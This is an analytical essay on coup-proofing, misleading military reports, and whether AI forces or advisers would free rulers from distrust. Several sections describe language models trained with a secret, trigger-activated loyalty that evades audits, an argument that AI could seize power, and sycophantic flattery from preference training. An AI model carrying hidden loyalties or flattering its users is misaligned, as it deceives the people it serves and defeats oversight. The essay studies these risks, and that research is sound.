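If the officers never admit that the army is unready, a report of readiness gives the ruler no information, and he stays at peace. He avoids disaster but also misses every attack that would have succeeded. He sends an unready army to war most often when candor is just above 25 percent, because the reports are then barely reliable enough for him to act on. Limited candor may therefore lead to more disastrous wars than no candor.

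A ruler can also misjudge how honest his officers are. Suppose he thinks they admit problems 90 percent of the time, but they never do. When they report that the army is ready, he puts the chance of readiness at 94 percent and expects to gain about 8 by attacking. He attacks only because he trusts them. The true chance is still 60 percent, so he should expect to lose 2.

Useless reports can also do harm when a ruler is already inclined to attack. If the chance that the army was ready were 80 percent before he heard any report, he would attack without asking his officers. He would be right about the odds and would gain 4 on average. But honest officers would stop him in the 20 percent of cases in which the army was unready, raising his average gain to 8.

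### Why rulers trust reports too much

Most rulers probably know that people flatter them. One reason they may still fail to allow for it is that they can only learn how honest their officers are by comparing earlier reports with what turned out to be true, and they have few chances to do this in peacetime.

A ruler may also be slow to notice that his officers have become less candid. If he purges several generals, the others may start hiding bad news within days, while he still trusts them because they spoke more freely for years. Officers who are afraid to tell him that the army would lose a war may still complain about boots and pay, so he could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they would also report more serious problems.

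Distrusting every officer is not a good solution, because it leaves a ruler to rely on his own theories, which led both Stalin and Saddam Hussein to reject accurate warnings. To discount reports correctly, he has to know which officers are lying and about what.

The enemy's behavior is another clue. Fearon points out that rational leaders should be suspicious of their own estimates, because the other side knows things they do not. If a supposedly weaker neighbor refuses to give in to a serious threat, the ruler should wonder whether it knows something about his army that he doesn't. But he can also tell himself that the neighbor is bluffing, as he would expect a weak state to do.

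### Which rulers start conflicts

If bad reports often cause wars, personalist rulers should be especially likely to start them, since their subordinates usually depend on them for jobs and safety. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks uses new measures of regime type to compare how often different kinds of dictatorships initiate conflicts, and finds that they differ substantially. Civilian regimes in which powerful insiders can hold the leader to account are no more belligerent overall than democracies.

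Weeks expects personalist rulers to be more willing to use force because nobody can reliably restrain or remove one who is too aggressive, and because the people who reach such positions tend to favor force. Neither reason requires the ruler to be misinformed. Military strongmen also start more international wars than juntas or civilian dictators do, perhaps because they have more reason to fear exile, prison or death if they lose power. All of these explanations could be true of the same ruler, so a high rate of conflict is only weak evidence of bad information.

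A ruler who fears a coup may even want a conflict. In *United We Stand?*, Belkin (2005) argues that leaders who feel vulnerable use international conflict to create rivalries within their armed forces, which makes a coup less likely. The more common view is that leaders start conflicts abroad to unite people at home. The book includes a statistical analysis of the Cold War, written with Evan Schofer, and a study of Syria.

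Belkin and Schofer's index of coup risk combines recent coup attempts, the strength of civil society and the regime's legitimacy. Powell used this index to study which states initiated disputes between 1962 and 2000, counting any case in which one state at least threatened another with force. The main analysis has 70,313 observations, each covering one state's behavior toward another in one year. States at the 80th percentile of coup risk were 72 percent more likely to initiate a dispute than those at the 20th, and 150 percent more likely to initiate one that became a war.

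These results support the idea that insecure rulers are more belligerent, but they do not show that the rulers misjudged their chances. Arbatli and Arbatli (2016), in *External threats and political survival*, find strong support for the view that involvement in international disputes helps deter coup attempts. A ruler could therefore start a dispute for his own safety while knowing exactly how weak his army was. In the $100 example, if war were worth an extra $45 to him in personal safety, he would refuse any share below $75. The enemy would give him at most $70, so they would fight even if both knew the true odds.

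Powell's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that coup-proofing leads rulers into war by mistake. Among states at high risk of a coup, those with a lot of counterbalancing had about a 1.1 percent chance of starting a dispute with a given state in a given year, compared with 2.2 percent for those with little. The chance fell from 1.1 to 0.32 percent as the number of separate forces able to resist a coup increased. If divided armies usually made rulers overconfident, we would expect states with more counterbalancing to start more disputes. The pattern is consistent with rulers knowing that their armies are weak, or at least distrusting their officers enough to be careful.

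Such rulers have good reason to be careful, because a badly run war can provoke a coup. Gambia sent poorly trained and equipped soldiers to Liberia in the early 1990s. Powell cites an account in which the government refused to bring home the dead and gave their families less than $50. Anger over this contributed to the coup that removed President Dawda Jawara in 1994.

Among autocracies at high risk of a coup, higher military spending per soldier went with a fall in the chance of initiating a dispute from 2.1 to 0.8 percent, while in democracies it went with a rise from 0.14 to 1.5 percent. Powell's explanation is that democracies have to spend the money on real military strength, while autocrats can use it to keep officers happy. An autocrat with contented officers has less need to create a distraction abroad, and his army may be no better at fighting.

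Powell's study is strong evidence against the view that coup-proofing generally makes rulers reckless. It is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about purges and punishment, because its structural measures count rival forces and don't capture officers' fear. Disputes are also much more common than wars, and many involve only threats. Coup-proofing could reduce the average number of disputes by making most rulers more cautious, while still leading a few into disastrous wars.

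### How false reports prolong a war

Fighting should help correct a ruler's mistakes about his army, since battles show how good it is, but he usually learns about battles from his officers. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that his army is good, meaning it wins 70 percent of its battles, and a 20 percent chance that it is poor and wins only 30 percent. If it loses its first four battles and he hears about all of them, he should now put the chance that it is good at 12 percent. If his officers report two of the defeats as victories and he believes them, he will still put it at 80 percent.

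Knowing about the deception helps only a little. A ruler who knows that his officers hide half their defeats should lower his estimate of the chance to 56 percent after hearing of two victories and two defeats. He may well still keep fighting when accurate reports would have persuaded him to stop.

Even in war, a ruler who fears a coup may keep the controls that make reports worse. Powell notes that Muammar Qaddafi of Libya often moved commanders unexpectedly during his war with Chad, and that the Libyans had to create division-level commands in the field. An officer who has just taken over a command during a war may not know its condition, even if he is willing to report it.

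False reports may do more to prolong a war than to start one. In the earlier example, the deceived ruler initially demanded $60, and the enemy would have given him up to $70. Suppose that after several defeats his true chance of winning has fallen to 10 percent, while continuing the war would still cost each side $20. The enemy now expects 0.9 × 100 - 20 = $70 from fighting on, so it will give him at most $30. If he knew his true chance, he would accept almost any offer. But if his officers have kept him believing his chance is 80 percent, he still demands $60, and the two sides can no longer agree.

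The enemy can easily misunderstand a misinformed ruler's refusal to settle. It can see that his army is losing and may expect him to ask for terms soon. When he demands a withdrawal instead, as Iraq did in late March 2003, the enemy may conclude that he has hidden reserves or will never settle. It might then prepare for a longer war or decide to remove him, even though better information might have changed his mind.

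This delay should be shortest when defeats are hard to hide. A general can claim for months that a distant village hasn't fallen, but can't hide enemy tanks in the streets of the capital. False reports are therefore most likely to prolong wars in which the front moves little and the outcome depends mainly on which side runs out of soldiers or equipment first.

A ruler may also continue a losing war despite accurate reports from the front. Talmadge and Piplani find that coup risk declines during long wars, so he may keep fighting because peace could bring back the danger from his officers. He may also expect the enemy to use a ceasefire to rearm and attack again. Robert Powell (2006), a different scholar from the Powell who studied coup-proofing, suggests that commitment problems of this kind may help explain what information-based theories cannot.

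## Whether AI forces would free rulers from the fear of coups

Coup-proofing exists because a ruler needs armed people whom he cannot fully trust. If AI systems could do their work, he might be able to manage without them. The argument goes like this:

1. A coup requires armed people who can refuse the ruler's orders or turn against him.
2. AI systems could do those people's work.
3. The ruler could make the systems obey him.
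4. He could then stop trading ability for loyalty, because no subordinate, however able, would be in a position to remove him.

The argument that AI forces would free rulers from the fear of coups is fairly persuasive for an army made up entirely of obedient machines, but no country has one. In a mixed force, replacing some people with machines can make others more dangerous to the ruler. Even a fully automated army would depend on the people who build, maintain and control it, and the ruler would have reason to fear them.

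### Who has made the argument

Most writing on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, concerns wars between states. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), by the political scientist Heather Roff, considers how dictators could use these weapons at home. Dictators have always relied on people to frighten the population, and have had to keep those people content with money and status. Machines don't need these rewards and don't oppose policies. Roff argues that a ruler who could automate repression might no longer need to satisfy his supporters, though people might still rise up against him.

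*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) similarly argues that autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place," so they have a reason to want algorithms that make some military decisions and reduce the number of people who fight. But Horowitz thinks nearly every kind of government has reasons to want military AI. Democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk, and rich countries with small populations can use it to make up for a lack of recruits. A dictator who buys combat robots may therefore have the same motives as Australia or Israel, so the purchase alone is poor evidence that he fears a coup.

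Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the danger at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which Davidson discussed in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). The paper raises three main concerns. Leaders who can rely on AI no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. An AI system may have a secret loyalty to someone other than the person it appears to serve. And a small group may have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. The paper's use of "coup" includes leaders already in office who use AI to escape legal limits, which is closer to Naudé's seventeenth-century sense than to the modern one. Replacing people who might refuse would mostly make a ruler safer, but secret loyalties and exclusive access could also be used against him.

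### Refusal also protects rulers

A machine force that reliably obeyed the ruler would not stand aside during a coup or an uprising, which Paine thinks dictators fear more. The argument is therefore right that coups have depended on people who can refuse the ruler's orders.

However, soldiers' refusal to follow plotters has also saved many rulers. The presidential guards in De Bruin's account resist plotters partly to keep their posts. A machine has no job to lose, so it resists plotters only if its designers made it do so. A plotter who gains control of it doesn't have to persuade it.

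This could weaken one of the forces that keep generals loyal. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general facing a severe external threat expected 0.125 from loyalty and only 0.10 from a coup, because he had to defeat the ruler's guards before he faced the enemy. Suppose the guards are machines and he can take control of them without a fight. His chance of getting past them rises from 80 to 100 percent, so the coup is now worth 0.5 - 0.30 = 0.20 and he rebels. (This extends their example and is not their calculation.)

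A plotter may also need to recruit fewer people to take over a machine force. If each recruit has a 5 percent chance of informing, as assumed earlier, a plot that needs three people with access to the control system has an 86 percent chance of staying secret, compared with about 60 percent for one that needs ten officers. Machines therefore protect the ruler only if taking control of them is harder than winning over the officers they replace.

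### Replacing soldiers

Soldiers can desert, provide the force for a coup, or refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines would remove those dangers, but it would also remove a check on commanders. A general who wants to seize the capital normally has to persuade or deceive his troops, but machines may simply follow his orders. A ruler who replaced his soldiers but kept human generals could therefore make a coup easier.

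A ruler facing a coup needs forces that can hold a ministry, arrest a general and control a crowd, and autonomous weapons that find and destroy targets can't do most of that. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed some autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a semi-autonomous weapon, to guard its border with the North. Horowitz also pointed out in a 2018 article that a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one could look identical from the outside because they differ in software.

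The United States is planning a headquarters for such forces. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. It would be the twelfth of the military's combatant commands, its top-level operational headquarters (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*). The Pentagon intends to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon issued guidance two months after the announcement (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan suggests that machines will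 soon do much more of the fighting, but it has little to do with coups, and it would add another command run by people.

A ruler could benefit long before machines replace every soldier. A reader commenting on Roff's article suggests that riot-control robots might need human operators, but fewer than the police they replace. The operators could work unarmed at a few sites, with digital records of what each one did and a few armed loyalists to guard them all. This seems more realistic than an army without people, and the ruler would have fewer people to keep content.

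A ruler with AI forces would still need some human enforcers. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

### Replacing commanders

Commanders can send units into the capital, coordinate with each other, or refuse to pass on an order. Replacing them with AI would remove the people best placed to organize a coup, but also people who might block one, since a corps commander who stays loyal can send troops against the plotters.

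Software helps commanders but has not replaced them. Ukraine trains targeting models on real battlefield data within Delta, its command-and-control system, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. Such a system can shorten the time between seeing a target and attacking it while leaving a person in charge.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent ranked the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Presidents Biden and Xi had reached an earlier agreement in November 2024 about human control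 over nuclear weapons (Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*).

Even a binding version of the 2026 agreement might not preserve generals' power to refuse orders. A ruler who personally approved every important order would keep a human involved. Unless the agreement also specified which humans had to take part, he could comply and still remove everyone between himself and the machines.

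### Replacing analysts and advisers

Staff analysts, who count equipment, study images and write plans, rarely command troops. But a coup needs planners, and an analyst who notices unexplained troop movements can warn the ruler. Automation has probably gone furthest in this kind of work. According to cep, militaries now use language models in active operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Horowitz explains that analysts' work is relatively easy to automate because programs like Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to analyze drone footage, don't threaten high-status military jobs or change how the services operate.

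A ruler can also use AI analysts to watch his human officers, which may be a more immediate use than replacing them. But Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any probabilistic system forces a choice between false alarms and missed threats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting. A sensitive system that flags 90 percent of plotters and 5 percent of everyone else would catch 18 plotters but also flag 499 loyal officers. A stricter one that flags 50 percent of plotters and 0.5 percent of everyone else would flag only about 50 loyal officers but miss ten plotters, which might be enough for a coup. A ruler who purges everyone the sensitive system flags will also give the remaining officers a reason to plot.

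Advisers help the ruler decide whether to fight, negotiate or retreat. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, introduce a collection of studies on the prospect that AI will increasingly enter decisions to go to war. An AI adviser with no ambitions would seem to solve the problem in Egorov and Sonin's model, where a ruler avoids able viziers because they can judge when to betray him. But an adviser without troops can't carry out a coup alone, and the ruler would still have to worry about the officers who could. (Whether the machine's advice would be accurate is a separate matter.)

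Automation seems to have advanced furthest in jobs that give people relatively little power to stage a coup. A ruler could have excellent AI analysts and still divide his commands, promote loyalists and forbid his generals to meet, because those measures protect him from people who command soldiers.

### The danger of the transition

Officers are unlikely to welcome being replaced by AI forces. Horowitz notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has been relatively hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. He also blames bureaucratic resistance for the failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. American officers resist through budgets and committees, but officers elsewhere might act against the ruler while they still command troops.

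De Bruin found that a new rival force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, which suggests that this danger is real. A machine army might provoke more resentment than a new guard, because it threatens to replace officers altogether. Suppose a ruler normally has a 5 percent chance of losing power to a coup each year. He spends five years building a machine army, during which the risk rises to 10 percent a year, and then it falls to 1 percent a year. He has a 59 percent chance of surviving those five years, compared with 77 percent if he left the army alone. The project would not improve his overall chance of still being in power until about the twelfth year.

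An old or impatient ruler might reasonably decide that introducing machines isn't worth the risk. Others could reduce the danger by introducing them slowly or waiting until the officers are weak, which is when rulers carry out purges in Sudduth's model. A war could also give rulers an excuse, because they could present the machines as a way to spare soldiers' lives.

### Knowing whom a machine serves

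A ruler who wants an obedient machine has to know that it is obedient. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. Lamerton and Roger built language models with a secret loyalty and then tried to detect it. Each model usually behaved like an ordinary assistant. But when a user held extreme views, and acting on them would benefit one particular politician, the model encouraged the user to act.

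The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations designed to bring it out, compared with at most about 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the trigger and at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. Auditors using five standard questioning techniques never detected it without knowing which politician the model favored, even when they knew the trigger. When they did know the politician, the best detection rate was only 17 percent.

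An auditor could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and trigger. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated test conversations for each combination. A ruler with 50 suspects and 200 possible triggers would need 200,000 conversations, and would still miss any suspect or trigger he hadn't thought of.

Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how concerning samples of the data were, and between a third and about 70 percent of the top-rated samples came from the planted examples. But Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might evade this check. A ruler who gets a model from abroad may also never see its training data. cep reports that Russia's military currently depends on other countries' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might do better, though the study didn't test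 them. The models were small and the number of audits limited, so the exact rates may not apply to military systems, but the experiment shows that a system can pass many tests and still serve someone else.

Generals hide their loyalties too, but a ruler can watch whom a general meets, promote his relatives and make sure that he would fall with the regime. These methods don't work on software. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a survey in which the soldiers who direct air strikes tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board. They thought that a pilot with "skin in the game" would perform better, although there was no evidence for this and other military personnel dispute the survey's findings. A ruler who has survived by choosing people who would lose everything if he fell might be similarly reluctant to rely on a machine that has no such stake.

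He could also make the opposite mistake and trust machines too much. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft after trusting incorrect signals from their automated radar. The crews had the final decision, but investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expect countries that feel less secure about their nuclear arsenals to accept more of the risks of automation. The same may be true of rulers who feel insecure about their officers, in which case the rulers with the most to gain from machine forces would test them least carefully.

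Machines that share software can also fail together. In 2007, a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line. A single flaw could affect every unit that uses the same program, whereas a disloyal colonel usually controls only one regiment. A ruler could buy separate systems from rival developers so that no single flaw affected them all. That would be a return to counterbalancing, and it might make it harder for the forces to share information in a war.

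An AI system could also pursue aims that nobody intended to give it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power would make it much easier for such systems to take power themselves, because that person would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. A ruler already in power would face the same problem if he dismissed his human officers because they might disobey him, since he would also lose the people who could stop the machines. No machine force has overthrown a government in this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems, but a ruler would have little opportunity to correct a mistake.

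### The people behind the machines

The main objection to the replacement argument is that the power to betray a ruler would move from officers to technical staff. Developers could build in a hidden loyalty, maintainers could alter or disable the machines, and anyone who can issue authorized orders could turn the force against the ruler. If the ruler hires inspectors to catch them, the inspectors would need so much skill and access that they could do the same damage themselves.

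Relying on engineers could recreate the loyalty-competence trade-off. An engineer good enough to find a hidden fault may be good enough to insert one. He may also have better prospects under the next ruler, or in another country, than an officer whose career depends on the regime. In Zakharov's model, this would make him less loyal. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) examines a related problem in the development of autonomous weapons, where states depend on private experts whom they also want to control. Even if those experts don't want a coup, a company that can withhold an update has some power over a government that needs it.

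A ruler who fears his engineers could divide them into teams, forbid the teams to talk to each other, plant informers among them and purge those who seem unreliable. These measures would probably affect engineers as they do officers. An engineer who finds that a third of the machines don't respond correctly may hide it if the ruler treats faults as sabotage. Frightened technicians could also fake progress, much as Saddam Hussein's weapons developers did.

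But technical staff would be easier to control than an army in some ways. They are few and usually unarmed, and they have no troops used to following them. A ruler could also divide control of AI forces among several people more precisely than he can divide control of human troops.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green describe a similar design problem for nuclear forces, the "always-never dilemma." The forces must always be ready to launch when ordered but must never launch without authorization. The political scientist Scott Sagan considers it effectively impossible to guarantee both. An AI force guarding a ruler would likewise always have to obey him and never obey a plotter.

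Suppose five officials each hold an electronic key to the machines (the numbers are invented). Each has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot and a 5 percent chance of refusing a legitimate order in a crisis. If any one key is enough to command the machines, the chance that at least one holder could turn them against the ruler is 23 percent. If all five are required, the chance that someone blocks the ruler's own order is also 23 percent. If any three are enough, both risks fall to about 0.1 percent.

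Requiring several officials to use their keys before an AI force can act gives a ruler an advantage over relying on human forces. A ruler can order a division not to move until three generals agree, but can't be sure that it will wait. The protection is weaker if the officials don't decide independently, and plotters recruit each other. The ruler also still has to trust whoever designed the keys to have made them work as intended.

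The ruler must also decide who commands the machines if he is ill or unreachable. If they obey only him, nobody can command them then, but naming a deputy gives that person a way to replace him. When Hafez al-Asad fell ill, he could use other units to block his brother Rifaat, but a ruler with a single automated force would have no other units to use against whoever controlled it.

Machine forces could therefore relax the trade-off for some jobs without ending it. A ruler with a reliable machine guard might let able generals train together and talk to each other, since they would have less chance of defeating the guard. He would probably still want loyal people to run the guard, and would face the same trade-off when he hired them.

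### The ruler's safety and the public's

A ruler's safety from coups does not always serve the public. Coups can bring civil war or a worse government, so people sometimes benefit when one fails. They may also benefit if a ruler who feels secure stops terrorizing his officers. But soldiers' ability to refuse orders limits what a ruler can do to everyone else, because he needs enough armed people willing to carry them out. If Roff is right, machines would remove that limit, and a ruler could ignore the interests of nearly everyone.

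An elected leader who wants to stay in office illegally currently needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and many of them might refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's concern that AI could remove the need for human cooperation applies to such a leader as much as to a dictator. An AI force built to reject illegal orders would preserve some of this protection, but someone would have to define which orders are illegal, and a leader planning to break the law would have good reason to oppose or change the design.

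The effects on other countries are also uncertain. Powell finds that coup-prone rulers with divided forces start fewer disputes, and doubts about their own armies may help explain this. A ruler with strong and obedient machine forces would have less reason to be cautious. He might know exactly what his army could do and start a war because he expected to win.

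## Whether AI would tell rulers the truth

A ruler could use AI to learn about his army without letting it command soldiers. AI has no career to protect and no family for the police to threaten, so it lacks a frightened officer's reasons to hide bad news. It can compare reports from every unit with satellite pictures and supply records, and send its conclusions directly to the ruler instead of up the chain of command. But people still supply its data, choose and train it, and decide what to do with its answers, so fear and flattery can affect what the ruler hears even if the AI is very capable.

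### Checking a readiness report

Suppose a brigade commander reports that 90 of his 100 tanks work and that 80 of them drove 150 kilometers in last month's exercise (all the numbers are invented). Each tank burns 4 liters per kilometer, so the exercise should have used 48,000 liters of fuel. The depot's records show 18,000 liters issued, enough for 30 tanks. The repair workshop lists 62 tanks waiting for parts, so at most 38 could have taken part. In satellite pictures, about 65 tanks did not move during the exercise.

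The commander may not have lied. The depot could have failed to record a delivery, or the exercise could have been shorter than planned. But three sources suggest that only 30 to 40 tanks work, so the system can recommend an inspection to check. An inspector picks ten tanks at random and asks their crews to drive them. If 90 of the 100 tanks work, the chance that five or more of the ten will fail is less than 1 in 1,000. If only 35 work, six or seven will probably fail.

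An inspector in Iraq exposed the freshly painted vehicles in much the same way, but Qusay kept the result from his father, Saddam Hussein. A system that reported directly to Saddam could have bypassed Qusay. In the earlier chain-of-command example, cutting the number of levels from four to one would raise the chance of bad news reaching the ruler from 41 to 80 percent.

AI would probably help most with fragmented information. If three corps commanders each plan to use the same 300 trucks, a system with access to all three plans can detect the conflict without the commanders having to talk to each other. A ruler could then forbid contact between commanders with less harm to his planning.

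However, a file listing every unit's position, fuel and readiness would also be very useful to someone planning a coup. Saddam would not let his army have maps of Baghdad. A ruler like him might withhold the records the AI system needs, or divide them among several systems that cannot share data.

### Frightened people enter the data

Officers will adapt once they know the system checks fuel records. The brigade commander can tell the depot clerk to write down 48,000 liters, and the workshop to shorten its list. Suppose a false report needs the help of three people. If they are outside his command and each agrees 70 percent of the time, all three will agree only 34 percent of the time. If they work for him and each agrees 95 percent of the time, all three will agree 86 percent of the time. The check is therefore much more useful when the records come from people he cannot promote or punish.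 A coup-proofed ruler may have an advantage here, because he already has rival agencies that could keep separate records.

Automatic fuel meters and satellites would leave fewer people who could be frightened into reporting falsely, although the fake Russian videos of captured villages show that officers can fabricate images too. Sensors also reveal little about whether soldiers will fight. Rulers could use AI to try to estimate this from soldiers' messages, but soldiers who think the security services read their messages will write only what seems safe to say.

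In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue that AI could leave autocrats worse informed for related reasons. AI seems to offer rulers a way to learn whether their subjects approve of them without surveys, open debate or elections. But the systems can be biased, and an autocracy has fewer ways to find out. Citizens of a democracy who see that an algorithm treats them unfairly can protest and may get it changed, while an autocracy's rulers may never notice the bias. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes the essay's conclusion that AI can weaken autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies."

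An invented example shows how such a spiral could develop. An army has 1,000 officers, of whom 100 write gloomy reports. The gloomy officers are as loyal as the others, but the security police already suspect them. The police investigate 50 of the gloomy officers and 45 of the other 900, and find something incriminating about 20 percent of those investigated in each group. Their files now list 10 percent of the gloomy officers as disloyal, but only 1 percent of the rest. A system that learns from these files will rate gloomy officers as ten times as likely to be disloyal. If the police use its ratings to choose whom to investigate next, the new files will seem to confirm the ratings, and the other officers will learn to write cheerful reports.

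The essay's argument is weaker for tanks than for public opinion, since an inspector can count tanks. The essay also appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and modern language models learn from more than a ruler's own files. A model trained mostly on foreign books and news may contain assessments of his army that nobody in his country could safely publish. Russia's military already relies on models from abroad. Saddam's human advisers also gave him poor information, so even a very flawed AI system could have been an improvement.

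### Officials and rulers who want a different answer

An official who installs an AI adviser may take the blame for its answers to the ruler. If he expects punishment for bad news, he can choose a more agreeable model or change its instructions. Operators usually give a language model written instructions that apply to every conversation, and an official could use these to make it describe shortages as temporary or avoid discussing how a war might end. Saddam's ban on intelligence analysis of American politics could easily have been written as such an instruction.

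The ruler can read a model's written instructions, unlike the unwritten habits of a general staff. An honest inspector could also run the model with and without the instructions and compare its answers. But the ruler would have to want to know how the instructions change the answers, and he may have written the instructions himself.

A ruler can also keep asking AI systems until one gives him the answer he wants. Replacing a chief of staff takes time and may provoke a coup, but replacing software or rewording a question takes minutes. If his army is unready and each of ten AI systems has an independent 20 percent chance of calling it ready, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will do so. Real systems often share training data and so make similar mistakes, which would lower this figure. But a ruler who stops asking as soon as he hears good news can still get false reassurance from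 systems that are usually right.

In the model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, even a rational dictator can end up in an information bubble as the stakes rise. This suggests that a ruler with more to lose is more tempted to prefer agreeable advisers. An AI adviser would give him less reason to fear competence, but he would still dislike bad news. Stalin replaced Ivan Proskurov with a more agreeable intelligence chief, and a ruler could replace an AI adviser in the same way.

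### How training on approval produces flattery

Even if nobody tampers with an AI adviser, its training may have taught it sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to give answers that people prefer. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This method rewards accuracy only when the people comparing the answers recognize it.

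In a standard version, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is

1 / (1 + e^(-*d*)),

where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose truth adds 1 to an answer's score when people can easily check it, and agreement with the user adds 0.4. A true but unwelcome answer then scores 1, a false but welcome one scores 0.4, and people choose the true one about 65 percent of the time. Now suppose the subject is so difficult that truth adds only 0.2. People choose the flattering answer 55 percent of the time. This is a slight preference, but a model trained only to maximize its score would give the flattering answer every time. Developers normally limit how far this training can change a model, so the real effect should be smaller.

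An AI model trained on people's ratings has much the same incentive as Prendergast's yes-men to tell people what they already believe. Developers can avoid this problem when a computer can check the answer, such as a fuel calculation, but nobody can check in advance whether an army would win next year's war.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, found evidence of this incentive in real training data. The researchers described pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things equal, people somewhat favored answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favored truthful answers, so training on approval pushes a model both toward agreeing with the user and toward telling the truth.

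On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Willison (2025) quotes its first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous." According to Willison, several journalists were already looking into the story. A ruler's private AI adviser might have only one important user, and nobody around him could safely complain that it flattered him.

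More recent evidence suggests that human approval is a weaker cause than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human choices. They counted how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest when the user was right. However, people preferred agreement more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear objections, as many rulers are.

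In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. They searched for attractive values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that could lead a judge to reward flattery. Training a small model to please judges that emphasized these values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training it to please judges that played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But a defense ministry that told its AI judges to reward "loyalty" or "confidence in victory" might well see a larger increase in inappropriate agreement.

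### An adviser that knows the ruler's opinions

Information about the user had the largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in systems as people use them. They gave 14 models messages from imaginary people, many of whom made claims that deserved correction. Placing a profile of the person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. A previous conversation also raised it, even one with a different imaginary person, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

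The study used single messages about ordinary subjects, so it does not show how often a model would mislead a head of state. But a ruler's personal AI adviser would probably have years of his speeches and conversations to draw on. The ruler could reduce the danger by having a clerk rewrite his questions in the style of a dry staff paper, without mentioning what he hopes to hear. He could even ask whether country A's army would beat country B's without saying which is his, though a capable model might infer it.

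An adviser can flatter a ruler without telling him anything false. Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 60 percent chance that his army is ready. His staff has six encouraging reports and six discouraging ones. Each encouraging report is twice as likely if the army is ready, and each discouraging one is twice as likely if it is not. Together they should leave his estimate at 60 percent. If the adviser mentions only four encouraging reports and one discouraging one, and the ruler takes them as a fair sample, he will raise his estimate to 92 percent. Checking the facts in the summary would not reveal the problem, because they are all correct.

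Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* describes a Princeton study that found this effect. Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling*, an online glossary, summarizes a 2026 MIT simulation in which even perfectly rational users could drift into extreme false beliefs. This was significantly more common when an adviser flattered them only 10 percent of the time. If that result holds for real advisers, even a ruler who thinks he is hard to fool would have reason to worry.

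### Admitting ignorance

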